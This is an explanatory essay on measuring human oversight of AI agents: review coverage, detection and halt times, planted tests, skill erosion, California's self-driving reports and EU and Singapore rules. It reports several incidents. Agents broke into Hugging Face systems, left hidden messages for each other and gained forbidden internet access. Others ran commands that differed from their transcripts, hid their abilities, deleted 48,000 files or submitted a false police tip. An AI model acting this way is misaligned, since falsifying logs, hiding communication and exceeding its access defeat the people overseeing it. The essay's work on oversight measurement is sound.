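Human approval is still worth requiring for a small number of actions. If a person catches only 5% of what the reviewer misses, as the testers did, asking them about every file edit wastes their time. But it takes only seconds to ask about deleting a live database, and one such deletion can have a consequence weight thousands of times that of an edit.

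## When fewer human checks mean loss of oversight

An organisation can lose oversight of its agents without having an accident. Suppose a company's agents update 50,000 customer records in a month, every update is correct, and nobody checks any of them. If the agents start making mistakes the next month, the company will find out only when a customer complains.

People have oversight of an agent when they can see what it does, understand it in time to act, and stop it. Each of these abilities has its own measure:

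coverage = actions reviewed before or after they ran ÷ all actions

detection time = time from an action to the moment a person notices the problem

halt time = time from the order to stop to the agent's last action

Counting known accidents can't replace these measures, because a company that gets worse at noticing accidents may record fewer of them. Counts of cases where agents deliberately work against their instructions have the same problem. Tom's Hardware quotes a warning from Anthropic's research arm that such behaviour could keep "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

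### Coverage by machines and by people

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees the agents that work on its own systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public use such figures to follow what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

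Park's Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), lists the results for August. About 30,000 agents were running at once on the most heavily used internal platform. Automated monitors checked 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

Coverage is therefore complete if automated monitoring counts, but close to zero if only human review does. If 30,000 agents each took one action a minute all week, they would take about 300 million actions. The monitors would block about 6,000 of these, and people would review 50 cases, or one for every six million actions. At one action an hour, people would still review only one case for every 100,000 actions. The 50 cases presumably exclude what employees read while working with their own agents, so the true human share is higher. A company should still publish automated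 and human coverage separately.

Like a high approval rate, the 0.002% figure could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitors miss most of what they do wrong. Park notes that to tell which, outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch known misbehaviour, and to have independent testers attack the monitors.

A monitor that catches more also raises more false alarms. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had AI models look for misbehaviour in agent transcripts that people had already labelled. When the models wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its abilities. At that rate, 1,000 harmless transcripts would produce 50 false alarms, as many cases as Anthropic's staff review in a week. Hall and Thompson conclude that these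 models are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case.

OpenAI used to monitor only its highest-risk research runs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it now monitors all training and testing in which its stronger models can use tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Machine coverage therefore grows with the agents' work as long as the company pays for it, while human coverage is limited by the fixed number of hours people have.

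Even complete coverage includes only what the log contains, and agents can falsify logs. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some of these agents had learned to run a different command from the one their transcript showed. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such substitutions, all small.

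### Two months to notice a false tip

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among several kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

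The case did little damage, but the delay would have been serious if the form had requested a payment or started an emergency response. The two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to tell the police. A company should log the two delays separately, since it would fix the first with better monitoring and the second with a clearer rule on whom to inform.

People can also notice an agent's action without understanding it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving each other messages on May 12, and that one gained forbidden internet access on May 26. An internal team saw both behaviours in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or see why the messages mattered. A security alert on July 19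 led to the investigation that uncovered what the agents had been doing.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access, May 26 | An OpenAI team sees such access, late May | Less than a week |
| Internet access, May 26 | Alert that starts the investigation, July 19 | 54 days |
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers, July 11 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, July 20 | 9 days |

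If OpenAI had recorded only when the first person saw something, its detection time would have been under a week. For control, the relevant time is 54 days, because nobody with the authority to stop the agents understood the problem before then. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

Average detection times are misleading because they leave out problems that nobody has noticed yet. If people find five problems within a day and miss another five, the average is under a day. A company can avoid this by planting harmless but clearly wrong actions in its agents' logs and reporting the share that people find within an hour, a day and a month.

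### More text than anyone can read

METR's investigation shows how much reading a single incident can require. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each the record of one agent's run, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Each investigator would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day for the three of them to cover them all.

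According to Hall and Thompson, many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were just one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading four words a second would need 52 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable" and warns that they may have made errors nobody caught. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators could check samples, but their conclusions depended on AI summaries of material that no person had read in full.

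Everyday work is approaching the same limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If the agents' output doubled again, reading it all would take the whole week.

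### How fast an agent can be stopped

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, a figure OpenAI disclosed in November 2026. The system covers every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure. If the system fails, model output stops, so a fault doesn't leave agents running with no way to halt them.

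The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job, so the full delay is longer:

time to stop a problem = detection time + decision time + halt time

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also limits decision time, halting the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An agent could therefore run for just over half an hour after an alert, and halt time would make up only about 2% of that. In the message board incident, both the decision time and the halt time would have been negligible next to the 54 days before the alert. Cutting halt time from 35 seconds to five would help only when detection and decision are already fast.

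Even 35 seconds is a long time for some actions. The Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in September 2026 would have deleted about 17,000 of them in that time. Stopping the model's output also may not stop what it has already started. If an agent has sent a cloud provider a request to delete a database, the provider will carry it out even if the model is then stopped.

A company can measure its halt time with unannounced drills. Someone orders a stop, then checks the log for when the last command finished, including commands from subagents and scheduled tasks. The slowest result matters more than the median, because people most need to be able to stop the agents that ignore stop orders.

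### Losing the skill to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation erodes the skills of the people who supervise it. A plant automates its routine work and leaves its operators to watch the machines and take over when something fails. But operators stay good at the work by doing it, so the more reliable the machines are, the less prepared the operators are for the rare failure. Bainbridge also warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, which their successors will have had no chance to learn.

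There is some evidence of both effects among people who use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

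In an experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in January 2026, 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who had AI help scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The experiment shows that people learn less with AI help, but it doesn't show that experts forget what they already know.

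Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as its agents did more of the work, which adds to Bainbridge's second concern. If other companies' hiring shifts the same way, in ten years fewer people will have the experience needed to judge an agent's code.

### Supervising at a higher level

The main counter-argument is that checking each action was never a good use of people's attention. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 study of autonomy that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Constant approval also slows work down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person. Employees there have started to build tools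 that show what their agents are doing and to monitor whole chains of agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". An hour spent on a tool that makes every deletion visible may well prevent more harm than an hour spent approving file edits.

This argument assumes that people will make the important decisions themselves once agents take over the details. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tested that assumption. In the study, 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

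Because the assignment was random, the agent's preference gave the analysts no information about which option was better. If each decision had two options and the analysts had ignored the agent, they would have agreed with it about half the time. The study shows that people can appear to be in charge of the important decisions while the agent largely determines them. It doesn't show that the analysts had lost any skill, and agreeing with the agent isn't necessarily a mistake, since such choices often have more than one reasonable answer.

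Supervising at a higher level is better than approving every action, but only if people form their own views. A team can test this by asking reviewers to write down their choice before they see the agent's recommendation, then counting how often they change it. It can also plant similar errors every few months. If the same people catch fewer each time, even with plenty of time to read, they are probably losing the skill to check.

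### Which measure falls first

The share of actions that a person reviews will usually fall before detection or halt times get worse, because people have about the same amount of time to read while agents produce more. Detection time lengthens later, since people notice an unreviewed mistake only after it causes trouble somewhere else. Halt time may not change, because a stop system works equally well whether or not anyone is watching.

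Approval counts would not show this drop in oversight. In the invented figures below, two teams start out the same, then both switch to an automated reviewer and double the amount of work their agents do. Team A uses the time it saves to read finished work, while Team B stops reading it.

| Per month | Both teams before | Team A after | Team B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
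| Actions a person approved beforehand | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Other actions a person read afterwards | 1,000 | 6,000 | 200 |
| **Share of actions a person reviewed** | 20% | 30% | 1% |
| **Typical time to notice a planted mistake** | 1 day | 6 hours | 3 weeks |
| **Halt time** | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |

Both teams' approvals fall by 98%, although one team has better oversight than before and the other has almost none. Measuring machine coverage would not distinguish them either, because the automated reviewer checks both teams' actions in the same way. The teams differ in what people read after the work is done, which most logs don't record.

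## Turning the measures into a warning indicator

A company, auditor or regulator could watch for weakening oversight by tracking four figures each quarter.

| Figure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Weighted share reviewed | Consequence weight of the actions people reviewed ÷ consequence weight of all actions |
| Catch rate | Planted dangerous proposals that people stopped ÷ all planted proposals |
| Attention per agent-hour | Minutes people spent on oversight ÷ agent-hours |
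| Detection time | Share of mistakes planted in finished work that people found within a day |

Multiplying the first two gives a rough estimate of how much danger people stop:

share of danger stopped = weighted share reviewed × catch rate

The estimate assumes that the actions people review are as likely to be dangerous as the ones they don't. The next table applies the estimate to an invented company whose staff spend 200 hours on oversight every quarter.

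| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Attention per agent-hour | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Weighted share reviewed | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Planted mistakes found within a day | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| **Share of danger stopped** | 48% | 48% | 30% |

In the second quarter, attention per agent-hour halves, but people still review the actions that matter and catch as many planted dangers as before. They have probably stopped reading harmless actions. In the third quarter, people approve far more work in the same 200 hours and miss most of the planted dangers. The weighted share still rises, so a company that published only that figure would appear to have improved.

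Harm can also grow while the percentages stay steady. If danger rises in proportion to agent-hours, twice as much gets past people in the second quarter as in the first, and more than five times as much in the third. An automated reviewer might stop most of it, so the company should give the reviewer the same planted tests and report its catch rate separately.

### Which changes should prompt action

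| Change | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Only attention per agent-hour falls | Agents are doing more routine work | Keep testing |
| Catch rate falls while the weighted share holds or rises | People approve actions without noticing the danger | Cut routine prompts and make the others clearer |
| Weighted share falls while the catch rate holds | A new rule, default or tool lets serious actions bypass people | Find the change and restore approval for irreversible actions |
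| Only detection time gets worse | People have stopped reading finished work | Assign someone to read a random sample |
| Attention, catch rate and detection time all get worse | The agents produce more than staff can oversee | Run fewer agents or remove their access to live systems |

The size of change that should prompt action depends on the company's own past figures and on how many tests it runs, because some changes will be due to chance. If each of the four figures has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter, and the figures vary independently, at least one will give a false alarm in about 19% of quarters and 56% of years. A company could therefore wait until two figures get worse together, or one gets worse twice in a row, before it cuts back its agents' work. It shouldn't wait if people suddenly start approving planted requests to delete live data.

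An auditor should choose the planted commands, because a company judged on its catch rate has a reason to choose easy ones.

### When the users change but their habits do not

An average over all users can change even when no one's behaviour does. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new Claude Code users turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions and very experienced users in over 40%. If those rates stayed at exactly 20% and 40% while new users' share of sessions grew from half to four-fifths, the overall rate would fall from 30% to 24%, and users would appear more cautious.

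The opposite error is more dangerous. If the rate rises to 25% among new users and 50% among experienced users during the same growth, the overall rate is still 30%, even though both groups have become a quarter more likely to turn off individual approval.

Reporting by fixed groups solves this. The company publishes the rate for each level of experience, then combines them using the mix of users from a starting quarter:

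adjusted rate = sum, over all groups, of (group's share of sessions in the starting quarter × group's rate now)

With the original half-and-half mix, the adjusted rate stays at 30% in the first case and rises to 37.5% in the second. The same method works for other changes in the mix, such as a shift from fixing code to operating live systems.

A company can also follow the same people from quarter to quarter to see whether individuals change. But new users gain experience, so their rate might climb from 20% to 40% even if this year's newcomers behave as last year's did. People who stop using the agent also drop out of the group. Publishing both series helps separate the effect of experience from a general change in habits.

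### What a perfect test score proves

An automated reviewer that stops all 300 planted commands in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is *p*, then:

chance of no misses in *n* independent tests = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a miss rate of 1% and 300 tests, the chance is about 5%. A reviewer that misses one dangerous command in 100 would therefore get a perfect score about one time in 20. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

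highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a miss

Thirty tests without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate as high as about 10%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a miss. A team of 20 people who each take one test a month would need more than 12 years to complete that many, so only automated reviewers can realistically demonstrate such low miss rates.

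The tests also have to be independent. None of the 720 attacks in the Trajectory Labs test described earlier succeeded against Claude with its reviewer on, which suggests a success rate below about 0.4% if the attacks were independent. But they were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If every repeat of a scenario would end the same way, there were effectively only 72 tests, and the limit is about 4%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the test left out.

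### California's reports on self-driving cars

California has already tried to track a new technology by counting human interventions. From 2014, companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads had to report each year how many miles the cars drove and how often they disengaged. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as the autonomous mode switching off because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over.

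Disengagements per mile in self-driving cars resemble interruptions per agent action, and both can fall for reasons other than better performance. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the lowest disengagement rate any company achieved fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. Better technology could explain this, but so could easier roads (the reports did not record road difficulty) or cars that were slower to hand over control.

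Companies also had to judge which takeovers counted. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said in its 2016 report that drivers sometimes took over to make the ride more comfortable or smooth the flow of traffic. The definition seems to exclude such cases, but the *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. If the regulator could read its own rule that broadly, companies' counts were unlikely to match.

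The reports also left out much of the driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) notes that they excluded simulations, private roads, testing in other states and anything a company did under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but there are no disengagement figures for the miles it drove under its deployment permit. The DMV warned that it did not design the reports to compare companies.

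Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use these reports in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* to show how accurate records can support false comparisons. They argue that before ranking companies, an evaluator must show that the event measures the ability in question, that each system had a comparable number of opportunities to fail, that the systems worked in similar conditions, and that the companies recorded events in the same way. Published figures for AI agents would fail most of these tests. For example, one company's interruptions may come from students' hobby projects and another's from engineers working on a bank's live systems.

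On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted regulations that end disengagement reporting, which it said "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report miles driven, crashes, system failures that made a test driver take over, and cars that stopped in traffic and needed a person to move them. Most of these requirements apply to commercial service as well as testing. During testing, companies must also report hard braking, which the DMV defines by the car's speed and deceleration and the road's speed limit. Some provisions took effect immediately and others will follow in stages, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

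Hard braking is a better model for agents than disengagement because a company has less room to decide what counts. A regulator could require companies to report each time they restored live data from a backup after an agent's action, or reversed a payment an agent made. These counts would depend less on whether anyone was watching, though someone would still have to notice the damage. The regulator should include scheduled agents too, to avoid repeating California's mistake of leaving out much of the activity.

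### A proposal for auditing agents in finance

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft circulated in September, proposes giving each agent a profile that states how independently it works, where it may work, what it may do and what limits it. A bank that claims a person approves every important action could then be asked to prove it. Each profile would cover one specific installation, because the same product is far more dangerous with access to live accounts than in a test environment.

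The draft has five levels of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and requests help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. To qualify for T2, an agent must also have an approval log showing that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what it proposes. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even if its settings require approval.

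To support a T2 claim, the bank would provide its approval times, edit rate and rejection rate, show what reviewers see, and have someone check the quality of a sample of reviews. It would also plant materially wrong proposals and block them before they caused harm. The planted tests matter most, because a low rejection rate alone can't show whether reviewers are careless.

For a T3 claim, the bank would time the handoff from agent to person. The draft separates the time a person takes to acknowledge the request from the time they take to gain competent control, and also covers what the agent did in between. Suppose an agent that monitors trades requests help, and an analyst clicks "accept" after 20 seconds but needs nine minutes to understand the case. A log that stopped at the click would record a 20-second handoff instead of a nine-minute one. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*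 (2021), California's disengagement reports for 2015 to 2017 included a similar figure, the time between a warning and the driver taking manual control.

The draft rates a profile by whether the bank has only asserted it, the bank has tested it, or an independent assessor has tested it. A profile's overall rating is that of its weakest part, so an outside test of the agent's access controls can't make up for an untested claim about human approval. Even an independent assessor would need the bank's approval logs, because a laboratory test can't show how the bank's staff behave on an ordinary day.

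The T2 criteria don't include a minimum approval time or catch rate, so two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same log. The scheme is also voluntary. In April 2026, US banking regulators left AI agents out of their guidance on managing model risk. Hsu and colleagues consider this a gap that the profiles could begin to fill.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, a category based mainly on a system's use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

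Article 14 does not generally require people to approve each action, but it does require oversight proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for some police and border work.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

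Article 14 doesn't specify any measurements, but the four quarterly figures could help a company show that it complies. Detection time is evidence that people notice malfunctions, and planted tests show whether they resist automation bias. A stop button that works in a drill would satisfy only one part of the article.

Singapore's framework for AI agents is non-binding but more specific. IMDA recommends human approval when an agent behaves unusually and before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

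IMDA also advises organisations to track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and to look for individuals whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Unusual figures are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that someone was careless.

### The dispute over mandatory approval

Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action. It argued in its February 2026 study, as quoted by the wiki jc-aiwiki, that such requirements "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents and would bear some of the cost of such rules, but its test of permission prompts supports the point, since people approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands.

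Anthropic prefers to let people approve a plan before the agent starts because, as its *Trustworthy agents* explains, users tend to most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single command. Such an error can cause serious harm. For example, a developer might sensibly approve "remove the old test data", and the agent could then delete the wrong storage volume.

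Others want to require human approval where mistakes are hardest to repair. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a bill that would require state agencies using AI to run critical infrastructure to have a person approve any plan or action the system proposes, with some exceptions. Staff who oversee these systems would also have to complete training and assess the oversight every year. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) supports a narrower rule, in which people review high-stakes or irreversible steps and routine work proceeds without them.

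The strongest reason to require approval of irreversible actions is that later remedies don't work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail with agents. It also warns that oversight can be burdensome enough to remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt users far less than requiring it for all actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible, so this rule would produce about 8 prompts per 1,000 calls. Kiro's users saw 158 per 1,000 before Kiro added an automated reviewer. Anthropic's objection to approving every action therefore doesn't rule out requiring approval for irreversible ones.

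A narrower rule would still fail if people clicked through the remaining prompts. It could also shift blame onto them. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* applies Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to workers who are left responsible for a system's failures. An employee with four seconds to judge an unreadable command could be held responsible for a deletion they had no real chance of preventing.

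A law that requires approval should also require evidence that approvers catch planted mistakes and can understand what they see. One way to help them is to explain complex commands in plain language, including any side effects, as IMDA says Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy does.

Regulators would also have to check how companies classify their agents' actions. If only irreversible actions need approval, a company can avoid prompts by labelling more actions as reversible. Even honest classifiers often disagree, as Waghmare and Sufi found.
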